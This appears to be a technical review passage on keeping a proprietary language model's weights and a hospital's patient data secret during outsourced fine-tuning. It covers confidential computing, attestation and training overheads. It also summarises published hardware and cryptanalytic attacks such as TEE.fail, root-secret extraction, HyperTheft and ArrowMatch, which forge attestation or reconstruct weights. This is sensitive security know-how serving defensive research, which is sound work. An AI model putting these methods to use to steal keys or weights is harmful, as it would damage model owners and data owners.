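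Fine-tuning makes the audit harder because a training program legitimately writes files, including logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from partway through training. A dishonest developer could hide pieces of letters in the logs, and a dishonest hospital could have a checkpoint sent to itself. Each owner should therefore approve the code separately and release its keys only after checking the attestation evidence itself.

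| What to check | Developer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Genuine chips in confidential mode, current firmware, encrypted GPU links | The same |
| Program | Weights and checkpoints never leave unencrypted | Letters never leave, including in logs and error messages |
| Input files | A malformed dataset can't take control of the program | A malformed model file can't take control of the program |
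| Tuned weights | They go only to the agreed place | The same, and the developer can't inspect them unless the hospital agreed |

The checks on input files are there because Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that bugs in reading weights or data could let an attacker run code inside the TEE. This risk applies to both owners here, because each supplies files to a program that holds the other's secrets.

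Administrators are another risk. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how an administrator of Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing cloud software, can use a standard command to enter a confidential virtual machine and read its sensitive data. Memory encryption doesn't prevent this because the administrator is working inside the protected area. The paper's system, EnclaveX, measures each application separately and releases keys only to an approved application. It also disables the functions that copy the contents of memory to a file. In outsourced fine-tuning, the administrator might work for the hospital or the developer, so the two owners need to agree that nobody can log in during training.

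The tuned weights are derived from both secrets, so the agreement has to specify where they go. The strictest choice is for the training program to encrypt them before they leave the TEE, under a key that only an approved inference program can obtain. The hospital could then use the tuned model without either owner holding a readable copy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention a similar approach for dangerous models, where even the owner shouldn't have access to the weights, but they leave its design to others.

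With LoRA, only the thin matrices are new, so the program could instead give those to the hospital and discard its copy of the backbone. The matrices are far too small to contain a copy of the backbone, and the hospital would still need the developer's model to use them. Giving them to the developer would be riskier for the hospital, since they may reveal something about the letters.

### What confidential training costs

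Confidential mode barely slows the calculations inside a GPU. Most of the slowdown in training comes from encrypting the data that GPUs send to one another. Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured this in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, using a server with Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200 GPUs. They ran each job with and without TDX and NVIDIA's confidential mode, keeping everything else the same.

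| Training job on eight B200s | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model, 41 billion parameters, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| The same model, 8-bit numbers | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Mixture-of-experts model, about 43 billion parameters | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

A dense model uses all its weights for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them. Asad and Grunseid summarise the training slowdown from protection as 10 to 13%, excluding the 8-bit run. The exclusion is reasonable because 8-bit training was slower than 16-bit training on this machine even without protection. At these rates, a training run that takes ten days without protection would take about eleven with it.

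The test used only one server. Eight B200s have about 1,460 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold GPT-3's weights four times over, but training a model of that size in full could need more. When the work is spread over several servers, confidential mode blocks the usual direct path between a GPU and the network, so data has to pass through the processors at both ends. Asad and Grunseid expect working across servers to be harder, but they didn't measure it.

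Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, reported far higher overheads. They studied data-parallel training, in which every GPU holds a full copy of the model, works on different examples, and combines its gradients with those of the other GPUs at each step. On four GPUs, confidential computing made a step take 8.68 times as long on average across six models, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL.

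The GPUs exchange gradients in bundles, and pass each bundle around a ring in several stages. The number of encryption and decryption operations per step is

4 × k × (n − 1)

where k is the number of bundles and n the number of GPUs. GPT-2-XL needed 142 bundles, which makes 1,704 operations on four GPUs. Using fewer, larger bundles helped a great deal, because one big encryption costs less than many small ones. With the best bundle size, a GPT-2-XL step took 3.03 times as long as normal on four GPUs and 1.62 times as long on two.

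These results came from an emulation, because NVIDIA hadn't released the drivers for confidential training on several GPUs. Lee and colleagues instead wrote encryption code that ran on the GPUs' ordinary computing cores. They checked it against a real H100 in confidential mode, and for language models the times agreed to within 1.3% on average. But the check used a single GPU, so it couldn't cover communication between GPUs, which caused most of the slowdown. In the GPT-2-XL test, each GPU also processed only one example at a time, so it did little calculation between exchanges of data with the others.

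Newer hardware probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. According to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, Blackwell has dedicated circuits that encrypt the links at close to full speed. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption reduced the bandwidth of the B200's links by 10% to 18%. The figure of 41.6 is therefore a poor forecast for Blackwell, though it shows how much time encrypting these links in software can add. When Lee and colleagues divided the weights between two GPUs instead of copying the full model to each, the extra time fell to 21%.

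Neither study tested LoRA. In data-parallel training, it should reduce the overhead considerably, because the GPUs would exchange gradients only for LoRA's thin matrices. It would probably help less in Asad and Grunseid's dense test, which split each layer's work across all eight GPUs, so they had to exchange activations as well.

### Why inference figures don't carry over

Much of the published data on confidential GPUs concerns inference, where the results vary widely:

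- On the eight-B200 server, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 3% of throughput for MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, when each request had 1,024 tokens of input and 2,048 of output. With four GPUs the loss was 1.5%. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, lost 34% to 39% on one B200 with standard software.
- Schambach and colleagues ran the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 on one H200 with TDX, using 128 tokens of input and 128 of output. The throughput overhead was between 35.0% and 62.8%, and tended to shrink as the GPU handled more requests at once.
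- NVIDIA reported losses of 1.0% to 7.5% for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on B300 GPUs with TDX.

Asad and Grunseid trace part of this variation to a fixed delay of about 12 microseconds each time the processor gives the GPU a piece of work. In one test, a step of text generation involved about 185 pieces, and the delays added 2.28 milliseconds to the usual 4.51. Better software can bundle the pieces together, and larger batches spread the delay over more requests. The times measured in the training tests were between 2 and 18 seconds, so delays of this size matter much less there, while traffic between GPUs matters more. A training budget therefore can't be based on a 3% loss in inference.

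Attestation adds almost no time. On the H200 machine, the combined check of the virtual machine and the GPU took about 1.16 seconds, and EnclaveX's check of the application added 0.015 seconds. The test machine was a pre-production model, so Schambach and colleagues had to skip one of Intel's signature checks, and they ran the verifier on the same server to avoid network delays. Even if a real check took several times as long, it would add little to a training run that lasts hours.

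### The guarantee and what it leaves out

Confidential computing is meant to stop a host that controls the hypervisor, the storage and the network from reading the weights while the program runs, or from altering the protected memory without detection. This protection holds only if the chips and their firmware work as designed and the approved software doesn't give the weights away.

The industry states a more modest aim. In a passage that Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, the Confidential Computing Consortium, a group of hardware and software companies, aims to reduce the host's access until attacks through it are no longer "economically or logically viable". An attack could meet that description because it takes more effort than it is worth, but the weights of a leading model would justify a great deal of effort.

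Attestation identifies the software that started but doesn't show that the software is harmless. A program with a back door still produces a valid report, and the owner can only find the back door by auditing the code. The report also describes the machine only at start-up, so it won't show that an attacker took control later. When someone finds a flaw in an approved program, the owner has to remove that program's measurement from the key service's list. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could otherwise run the old version and use the flaw to reach the weights.

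The outputs that both parties have agreed to can still reveal information. For example, a TEE does not prevent distillation from the tuned model's answers. During training, the developer may receive loss figures and the hospital may receive sample letters, and either could reveal more than the other party expected. The host can also see how long operations take and when data moves. Leaks through timing and other side effects of a calculation are called side channels, and AMD and NVIDIA do not promise that their designs protect against many of them.

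The host can also stop a training run at any time, because it controls the electricity, the network and the schedule. Encryption cannot prevent this, but regular encrypted checkpoints, with copies kept elsewhere, limit how much work the owners would lose.

Everything that could break the guarantee if it were faulty or malicious belongs to the trusted computing base. In the hospital's case this includes:

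- the processor from AMD or Intel, with its firmware and signing keys
- the GPUs from NVIDIA, with theirs
- the operating system and drivers inside the virtual machine
- the machine-learning libraries and the training program

That is still a lot of software, and any component could contain a flaw, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend removing every one the program doesn't need. Asad and colleagues describe confidential computing as replacing trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one, the chip maker. When the system includes NVIDIA's GPUs, the owner has to trust two chip makers.

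The owner must also still trust the cloud company to some extent. AMD's design is meant to protect against a company that uses the hypervisor to attack, but it relies on the company not to tamper physically with the running machine. This is a substantial assumption, because researchers have published working attacks through both physical access and firmware flaws.

Encryption also has to protect the stored weights for as long as they are valuable. A host can copy the encrypted file on the first day and wait for the key to leak or for someone to break the encryption. The owner can't delete that copy by stopping the virtual machine or cancelling the contract.

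### How much of NVIDIA's design outsiders could inspect

Trusting a chip maker would be easier if outsiders could examine its work. Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University tried to examine NVIDIA's confidential mode. Most of the system is closed, so they had to reconstruct it from several kinds of evidence.

They could read NVIDIA's open-source kernel drivers and modify them to record how the software communicated with the GPU. For closed-source software outside the GPU, they substituted altered libraries and observed the effects. They also collected attestation reports and certificates, measured how many of the GPU's control registers the host could still reach, and examined the routes data takes between the processor and the GPU. They reported all their security findings to NVIDIA.

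Gu and colleagues couldn't inspect the firmware inside the GPU, whose components set up the protected mode, create keys and sign the attestation reports. They had to infer each component's role from outside behaviour, talks and patents. NVIDIA attributed attestation to one component in a talk and to another in its patents, and the reviewers couldn't settle the details. They consider the difference unimportant for security because both components are inside the trusted boundary. Still, it shows how little an outsider can confirm about the component that signs the reports.

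The review also covered only one GPU at a time. The test server had AMD processors and eight H100s, but its confidential mode didn't support using the GPUs together, so the reviewers attached a single H100 to each virtual machine. They could discuss multi-GPU protection and the newer direct connection to protected memory only in theory. A developer that fine-tunes a large model needs multi-GPU protection most. Asad and Grunseid ran eight GPUs with encrypted links, but they measured only speed and assumed the boundary was secure.

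## What have attacks on the hardware shown about that promise?

Other researchers have tested the boundary that Asad and Grunseid took for granted, and several have broken through it. The most serious attacks require physical access to the machine. The host can open the case, attach equipment and take as long as it likes, while a hacker or another tenant normally has to reach the server over the network.

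Chip makers mostly don't promise protection against physical attacks. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, distinguish passive attacks from active ones. In a passive attack, someone might remove the memory chips and read them elsewhere, which memory encryption is meant to stop. In an active attack, someone tampers with the hardware while it runs. Intel and AMD both exclude active attacks from their threat models, the lists of attacks a design is meant to withstand. A model owner who uses confidential computing because it distrusts the host therefore gets no promise of protection against active attacks, which the host is best placed to carry out.

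### Why repeated data shows through the encryption

Current server processors encrypt memory deterministically. The same value at the same address always produces the same encrypted value, as long as the key stays the same. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HyperTheft*, write the calculation as

c = P(v ⊕ m) ⊕ m, with m = T(a)

Here c is the encrypted value, v is the original value, and a is its address. T turns the address into a mask m, ⊕ combines two strings of bits, and P encrypts with the secret key. Someone who watches the encrypted memory can see when a value repeats, even though they can't read the value directly. If a secret determines which of a few possible values a program writes, the pattern of repeats can reveal the secret.

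Intel's SGX technology, which protects single programs instead of whole virtual machines, originally avoided this weakness by encrypting data with a value that changed on every write. That version ran on PCs and could protect up to 512 megabytes, too little for a model as large as GPT-3. Intel dropped the changing value in its server chips so they could protect up to a terabyte.

### Forged reports from a fully updated machine

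Chuang, Seto and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed the TEE.fail attack in October 2025 and published it at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. The attacker needs physical access to a server and control of its system software, and a host has both. The researchers observed encrypted traffic between the processor and its memory with equipment that cost under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

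Researchers extracted the Intel-certified key used to authenticate attestation reports from a fully updated fifth-generation Intel Xeon processor. With this key, they could sign false SGX or TDX reports that passed verification even though no TEE was running.

The researchers also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running workloads outside any TEE. They presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own, alongside a forged report for the virtual machine, without breaking the GPU's own protection. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* quotes them explaining that NVIDIA's scheme uses the confidential virtual machine as its trust anchor. The applications they tested included a front end for a language model.

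In the running case, if the developer's key service accepted a forged report, the host would get the exact weights of the entire model, and the developer might never find out. The equipment for the attack costs the same however valuable the model is. Chuang and colleagues didn't try the attack on a proprietary model, but they defeated the checks that the key service relies on.

The result for AMD was narrower. On a server with AMD's recent Zen 5 processors, the researchers recovered signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, but not the key that signs AMD's attestation reports. The machine had AMD's ciphertext hiding switched on, which stops the hypervisor from seeing encrypted memory, and the program used constant-time code, whose running time doesn't depend on the secret. The researchers, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), said neither measure is enough against someone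 who can watch the memory traffic. The article reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

Two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, came out shortly before TEE.fail. Both worked on DDR4, an older type of memory, while TEE.fail works on DDR5, which current confidential servers use. WireTap, like TEE.fail, only observes memory traffic, while Battering RAM interferes with it by making several addresses lead to the same place in memory. TEE.fail is the main concern for a developer renting recent confidential GPUs, because it reaches the virtual machines those GPUs depend on.

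### The chip makers' position

Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change the company's earlier statement that such physical attacks are out of scope. Intel also told the researchers that a microcode update (a change to a processor's built-in low-level instructions) could not alter the memory encryption in existing chips. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because such attacks are out of scope. AMD gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, about an attack reported by a group that included Battering RAM's lead author.

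AMD has made at least one exception, releasing updates against an attack that it also considered outside its threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists these updates, from November and December 2025, for four series of EPYC server processors. But the exclusions cover more than physical tampering. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* also puts a set of attacks by a malicious hypervisor out of scope and advises software developers to use constant-time code.

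The chip makers have a reasonable case if the customer trusts the company that runs the data centre. A bank that rents from a large cloud company mostly fears hackers, other tenants and a rogue administrator working remotely, and confidential computing makes attacks by all three harder. To attach equipment to a particular server, staff would have to get past guards, cameras and colleagues, and the company would risk its business if customers found out.

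That answer is weak when the host is the suspect. Chuang and colleagues point out that many applications use TEEs so that nobody has to trust the operator. The clearest case of an untrusted host would be the hospital's own server room. Huang and colleagues' SOLID design, for example, hides a model's first layers in secure hardware on the customer's premises, where the customer has unlimited physical access. A small company that rents out GPUs falls in between, since it has less reputation to lose than a large cloud company and perhaps fewer people who would notice an attack.

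### A root secret taken by software alone

Physical access isn't always necessary. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used only software to extract the secret behind AMD's attestation keys from an EPYC Milan (7003 series) processor, the first generation with SEV-SNP. The attacker controls the host's software and can replace the firmware stored on the motherboard, which a host can do remotely through the server's management system. AMD's threat model is supposed to cover a host with this kind of control.

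AMD had designed its keys to survive a flaw in old firmware. Each chip contains a root secret, and firmware with security version n receives only a value derived from it. In simplified form, this is

seedₙ = H applied 255 − n times to the root secret

where H is a hash function that nobody can practically run backwards. Firmware with version 10 gets the result of 245 rounds. An attacker who steals that value can hash it again to get the values for older versions, but can't work back to version 11. The attestation key depends on this value, so a machine with outdated firmware shouldn't be able to pass as an updated one.

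The design works only while the root secret stays hidden. Shen and Qin used a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the chip's security processor, then recovered the root secret through a second weakness. With that secret, an attacker can forge a valid report from the chip for any firmware version. The developer's key service checks the firmware version before releasing the weights, but a forged report can pass that check.

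AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) describes the first step as a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that is not possible on modern firmware. In April 2026, AMD told the researchers that its internal expert saw no need to act on the second step, because it depends on the first and therefore on a flaw already disclosed.

The objection that the attack needs old firmware isn't convincing when the attacker is the host, because the host chooses which firmware to load. Shen and Qin's threat model lets the host reinstall an old version, and they report that the permanent start-up code in these chips has no protection against this. AMD introduced the versioned keys to keep customers safe even if someone broke old firmware, and the finding is that the keys failed to do so.

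Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, so it is weak evidence about AMD's later chips. But it does show that software can later achieve what a physical attack did first. In 2021, another group obtained the same kind of secret by physically disturbing the chip's power supply, a method that a chip maker could dismiss as out of scope. Five years later, Shen and Qin obtained it through software, without touching the machine.

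### Building a working copy from encrypted memory

Unlike the attacks above, which expose keys, HyperTheft targets the weights themselves by observing a model's encrypted memory while the model runs under AMD's SEV. The attacker doesn't decrypt anything or query the model. The attacker knows only what type of input the model takes, such as chest X-rays, and whether the model sorts inputs into categories or predicts a number.

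Yuan and colleagues trained a separate network to turn a record of repeated encrypted values into weights for a substitute model. The substitute does the same task with different weights, so the attack resembles the imitation attacks on split learning more than theft of the original file. They tested the attack on 17 combinations of small models and tasks and generated more than 8,000 sets of weights.

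- With two categories, the substitutes were 77% to 97% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. Each needed a record of only one run of the original. On chest X-rays the range was 83% to 89%.
- With ten categories from ImageNet, a single basic substitute for one standard image model was 68% to 73% accurate, where guessing would give 10%. When 21 substitutes voted on each answer, accuracy rose to between 91% and 94%.

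Starting from a substitute also reduces the number of queries needed for ordinary copying. To build a copy that was 90% to 95% accurate, an attacker starting from nothing needed at least 80% as many queries as there were examples in the original model's training set, compared with about 15% when starting from HyperTheft's weights. The substitutes also leaked a little about the training data. For chest X-rays, an attacker using them could correctly tell whether a given picture had been in the training set about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

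These results don't show that the method would work on a large language model. As in the VGG-11 tests, the data had at most ten categories, and the substitutes were small networks. The tested models ran on an ordinary processor, while a large model does most of its work in the GPU's own memory. Yuan and colleagues also used existing tools to record the encrypted memory, so their contribution is showing what an attacker could learn from such a record.

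Park, Kong and colleagues (2026) note in *DNN Latency Sequencing* that software on the host can't read SGX's encrypted memory even with full privileges, so attacking Intel's chips in this way would require physical access. They also say that a microcode patch can mitigate the AMD leak HyperTheft used. Yuan and colleagues were less optimistic about fixes. They wrote that one proposed change to the encryption would slow programs considerably and that vendors hadn't adopted it. They suggested, but didn't test, adding tiny random changes to a model's intermediate results so that fewer values repeat.

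Park and colleagues recovered the structure of small models from SGX by timing individual instructions, without physical access. Their accuracy was between 93.6% and 97.3%, depending on the software library. A model's structure includes the number and type of its layers but none of its weights, so leaking it would matter much less to the developer than leaking the weights.

The attacks affect different hardware, and only some have fixes:

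| Attack | Hardware | Access needed | Fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap and Battering RAM | Third-generation Intel Xeon with DDR4, according to Intel | Physical | Intel considers them out of scope |
| TEE.fail | Fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon, Xeon 6, and AMD's Zen 5 EPYC | Physical, plus control of the system software | None planned by AMD; Intel's existing chips can't get new memory encryption |
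| Root secret extraction | AMD EPYC Milan | Software and stored firmware | AMD blocks the first step in firmware from 2021 onwards, but a host can reinstall older firmware |
| HyperTheft | AMD SEV | A view of the encrypted memory, through software or physical access | Zen 5 can hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but not from physical observation |

### Checking where the machine is

A lasting fix for the memory attacks would require new hardware, so most responses rely on keeping attackers away from the machine. But an ordinary attestation report identifies the chip and the software, not the machine's location. A dishonest operator could therefore claim to rent from a well-guarded data centre while running the program on a server in its own office.

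*Proof of Cloud* closes this gap with a second piece of evidence. Many servers have a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that records which software the machine started, and cloud companies also offer virtual versions. The cloud company certifies the TPM as its own, and the model owner checks that the TPM's record and the TEE's report describe the same running machine. An operator therefore can't combine a report from a machine in its office with a TPM from a data centre. Rezabek and colleagues built this for Intel TDX on Google Cloud and proved in a formal model that it withstands such substitutions even when the host's software is malicious. It doesn't yet work with AMD's SEV-SNP, which can't report software changes made after start-up in the way the method needs.

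The proof assumes that the cloud company won't physically attack its customers. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a trusted third party, arguing that it would lose more in reputation and future business from such an attack than it could gain. That is plausible for most workloads but less certain for the weights of a leading model, and it assumes that someone would discover the attack. An earlier paper, *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues, 2025), argued that such checks don't require customers to trust the provider more than they already do, because they already rely on it for physical protection. That is right, but it means that confidential computing never removed the need to trust the host.

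Sakurai (2026) proposes a simpler check in *TEE Anchor* that doesn't need a TPM. Every processor with a TEE has a unique number. The organisation running a server signs a certificate for that number, and the model owner checks that it matches the number in the attestation evidence. If someone steals a key from a machine elsewhere, the chip maker's certificate still links the key to that machine's number, so a report forged with the key fails the check. The organisation can also withdraw a certificate without waiting for the chip maker. The check added about 5 milliseconds on Intel TDX, and the design covers chips from Intel, AMD and Arm.

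Intel offers a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD offers one only to cloud companies that register with it. In all of these schemes, the certificate is only as trustworthy as the signer's physical security and staff. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's machines. If the hospital hosted the training and signed its own certificate, the developer would learn only that the machine belonged to the hospital, the party it was worried about.

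The Proof of Cloud Alliance spreads the trust among its members, who jointly keep a public register linking processors to physical locations. According to Sakurai, members can witness the machine in person and attach tamper-evident tags when it is registered, and new entries need a majority vote. The developer would have to trust the members and their inspections, and an inspection can't show what happens to a server after the inspectors leave. In their earlier paper, Rezabek and colleagues mention another option, where an independent body certifies the site and sensors detect anyone opening the machines. They give Apple's private cloud as an example. This would suit a server at the hospital better than a certificate from the hospital, though the developer would need to trust the certifier and whoever responds to the alarms.

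Location checks also don't prevent the Milan attack, because a dishonest administrator could carry it out remotely on a server in a well-guarded data centre. The chip's number would still be on the approved list, and the forged report would show current firmware. A developer can avoid that risk by having its key service refuse all Milan processors.

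## Is it enough to put only part of the model in protected hardware?

Protecting a whole model during training takes a confidential GPU, and many machines don't have one. Few accelerators outside NVIDIA's recent server range have mature support for confidential computing, according to *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026). Phones, laptops and older servers have at best a TEE on the main processor, which is slow at multiplying large matrices and often has little protected memory. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reports that running a whole model there can be up to 50 times slower.

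Partial shielding avoids most of that overhead by running a small part of the model in the TEE and the rest on an ordinary GPU, whose memory the host can read. Some designs keep chosen layers or weights in the TEE and leave the others unprotected, assuming the exposed part is of little use alone. Others disguise the weights and have the GPU do the heavy multiplication with them. The TEE then converts the output into the correct result, using secret information about how the weights were disguised.

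Most of these designs are for a company that installs a finished model on a customer's device, so the likely thief is the customer. In the running case, the customer would be a hospital that wants the developer's model on a server it already owns.

### What a public relative gives away

Zhang and colleagues reviewed 15 papers on partial shielding and tested one system from each of five approaches. Their attacker could ask the model to label some pictures, fewer than 1% as many as were in its training set. The attacker also had the public model from which the owner had trained the secret one. Earlier tests mostly hadn't given the attacker this public model, although owners commonly start from one because it saves money and improves accuracy.

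The researchers scored each system by the accuracy of the attacker's copy, then divided this by the accuracy of a copy made when the whole model was in the TEE and the attacker saw only its answers. A ratio of 1 means the exposed part didn't help the attacker. The table shows one case, the image classifier ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 (where guessing would score 10%), and the average ratio over twelve cases.

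| System | What stays in the TEE | Copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | 95.9% | 4.28 |
| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 87.6% | 3.92 |
| Serdab | The first four layers | 93.9% | 4.03 |
| Magnitude | The largest 1% of the weights, and the non-linear steps | 89.9% | 3.91 |
| SOTER | A random 20% of the layers; a secret number multiplies the rest | 92.6% | 3.76 |
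| ShadowNet | The non-linear steps; the GPU gets disguised weights | 91.6% | 4.28 |
| Full shielding | Everything | 19.9% | 1.00 |

None of the five protected the model nearly as well as full shielding, and ShadowNet did no better on average than leaving the model unprotected. Serdab's result limits what an owner can conclude from SOLID, which also hides the first layers but was tested against attackers who had to start those layers from random numbers.

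Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to owners training the model before dividing it. Training changes weights throughout the model, so the part left outside the TEE contains some of what the owner wanted to hide, and the public model is a good substitute for the rest.

Moving more of the model into the TEE usually helps only once nearly all of it is there. For the four systems with an adjustable share, the researchers looked for the smallest share of the computation that brought copying down to the level of full shielding. The averages ranged from 82% to 95%, and in 35 of the 48 combinations of system, model and dataset, the share was 100%. The researchers found no way to predict the share without running the attacks.

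The proposed remedy, TEESlice, divides the model before training. A public model runs on the GPU with its weights unchanged. The owner attaches small extra pieces, called slices, trains only those on private data, and keeps them in the TEE with the non-linear steps. Training starts with many slices and repeatedly removes the least important ones, as long as accuracy stays within 1% of an ordinary model's. The TEE adds random noise to the data it sends to the GPU and can check the GPU's calculations.

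TEESlice's average ratio was 1.23, with about 5% of the computation in the TEE. On a desktop with an Intel TEE, ResNet18 ran six to eight times faster with TEESlice than with full shielding, but four to six times slower than with no protection.

TEESlice doesn't help the developer in the running case, because it protects only what the owner adds to a public model, and the developer's entire model is secret. It would suit a hospital that tunes an open model on its own records and worries that the tuned model contains traces of patient data. Zhang and colleagues tested for such traces by measuring how often an attacker could tell whether a picture had been in the training set. The attacker was right between 58% and 70% of the time on average against the five older systems, and 50% of the time against TEESlice, the same as guessing.

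### ObfuscaTune

Frikha and colleagues' ObfuscaTune is much closer to the hospital's problem. It fine-tunes a proprietary language model on someone else's private data, using a cloud company's machines. It keeps the input and output layers, the normalization steps and other parts with few weights in the TEE. It obfuscates the attention and feed-forward weights before sending them to an ordinary GPU.

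1. The developer sends the model to the TEE, which multiplies the large weight matrices by secret random matrices and passes the results to the GPU.
2. The hospital sends encrypted letters to the TEE, which decrypts them, runs the input layer and disguises the activations to match the weights.
3. The GPU runs the large multiplications of one layer and returns the result.
4. The TEE removes the disguise, does the steps that wouldn't work on disguised numbers, and disguises the activations again for the next layer.
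5. After the last layer, the TEE calculates the loss, and the training step continues backwards from there.

The disguise works because a matrix and its inverse cancel. If X stands for the activations, W for the weights and R for the secret matrix, then

(XR)(R⁻¹W) = XW

The GPU receives XR and R⁻¹W but neither X nor W. However, computers round numbers, and some matrices magnify the rounding errors, which then build up from layer to layer. Frikha and colleagues therefore use only orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the activations without stretching them. GPT2-small, the smallest model they tested, scored 16.8% on WebQuestions with orthogonal matrices and 0% with arbitrary random ones.

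For GPT2-XL, ObfuscaTune matched ordinary fine-tuning almost exactly:

| Method | WebQuestions | OpenBookQA | PIQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 32.4% | 34.2% | 74.1% | 93.5% |
| ObfuscaTune | 32.6% | 33.2% | 73.9% | 93.6% |
| Offsite-tuning | 19.9% | 28.2% | 73.6% | 93.2% |

Unlike offsite-tuning, it trains with the real model, so an imperfect emulator doesn't degrade the result. But training took 1.5 times as long as normal for GPT2-small and 4.3 times as long for GPT2-XL. These tests used a second GPU in place of the TEE, so they don't show how the system would perform with a slow protected processor. Only 5.2% of GPT2-XL's parameters stay in the TEE, but the TEE does a larger share of the computation than that suggests, because it must repeatedly multiply by full-sized matrices to add and remove the disguise.

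If the TEE has to be a confidential GPU, the developer could instead run everything on confidential GPUs. Asad and Grunseid found that this added 10% to 13% to training time on Blackwell hardware. Frikha and colleagues argue that ObfuscaTune needs fewer of these expensive GPUs, but that argument was stronger when confidential GPUs were rarer.

The case for its security is that the host sees fewer equations than there are unknown matrices, so infinitely many combinations of weights and activations would fit these equations. Some values inside attention reach the GPU undisguised, but the paper argues that a host can't interpret them without sending its own texts through the model, and the TEE accepts texts only from the data owner.

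Frikha and colleagues ran no attacks, explaining that they would first have had to remove protections such as the check on who may send texts. Their argument also assumes that the host starts with no idea what the weights look like, and it doesn't cover a host that is also the data owner, as the hospital would be on its own server. The LoRA matrices are on the ordinary GPU too, and in their security analysis they don't discuss what these matrices might reveal about the letters.

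### Shuffled and rescaled weights

ObfuscaTune's full matrices require too much computation for designs meant for phones and laptops. For l tokens and an n-by-n weight matrix, undoing the disguise would take the TEE about n²l steps, as many as doing the multiplication itself. Most designers therefore shuffle the columns of the weight matrix, multiply each column by a secret number, or do both, which the TEE can undo in about nl steps. With n at 1,024, that is roughly a thousandth of the work.

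*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested five such systems on language and image models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Shuffling and rescaling the columns does not change any column's direction (the proportions between its numbers), and fine-tuning barely changes it. The disguised columns therefore still resemble those of the public model the owner started from, although the systems' designers had assumed that nobody could recognise them.

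The attack, ArrowMatch, needed that public model and a few labelled answers, again fewer than 1% of the training examples. Its copies were on average 1.67 times as accurate as copies of a fully shielded model, compared with 1.70 times for copies of an unprotected model. With GPT2-XL on a test of whether film reviews are positive, copies of three of the five systems scored 94.95%, the same as the original, and copies of the other two came within 0.3 points of it. A copy of the fully shielded model scored 66.97%.

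Wang and colleagues also tried the obvious attack, using the disguised weights as they are. It did worse than an attack with no weights at all, which probably explains why the systems had looked safe to the people who built them.

ArrowCloak, the defence that Wang and colleagues proposed, changes the directions. It replaces each column wᵢ with

wᵢ′ = pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

and then shuffles the columns. The numbers pᵢ and qᵢ are secret and differ from column to column. The secret direction v is the same for the whole matrix, so the TEE needs only one small extra multiplication to correct the GPU's results. In the group's own tests, ArrowMatch's ratio fell from 1.65 against the best earlier defence to 1.10 against ArrowCloak. GPT2-XL took 6.4 seconds per input, compared with 23.3 seconds under full shielding.

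### How ArrowCloak failed

Besides reporting test results for ArrowCloak, Wang and colleagues argued that recovering the weights amounts to solving "learning with errors", a problem that cryptographers believe is hard and have used to build new kinds of encryption. In August 2026, Liu and colleagues showed that the argument runs in the wrong direction. To prove that the disguise is as hard to break as the problem is to solve, a designer must show that anyone who could break the disguise could also solve learning with errors. Wang and colleagues had only rewritten their own problem to look like learning with errors, and an easy problem can be rewritten that way too. The rewriting also contained an arithmetic mismatch and didn't produce the random numbers that learning with errors requires.

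A flawed proof doesn't show that a disguise can be broken, so Liu and colleagues looked for a practical weakness and found one in the shared direction v. ArrowCloak hides each column well enough on its own, but the host sees every column of the matrix, and all of them carry traces of the same mask. The designers had assumed that hiding each column individually was sufficient.

The new attack needs only the public model, its published structure and the disguised weights. The attacker doesn't need to query the secret model or see any of its training data, so query limits and monitoring don't prevent the attack. In six tests it matched between 99.92% and 100% of the disguised columns to their public counterparts. The rebuilt classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of inputs, and their accuracy differed by at most 1.59 percentage points.

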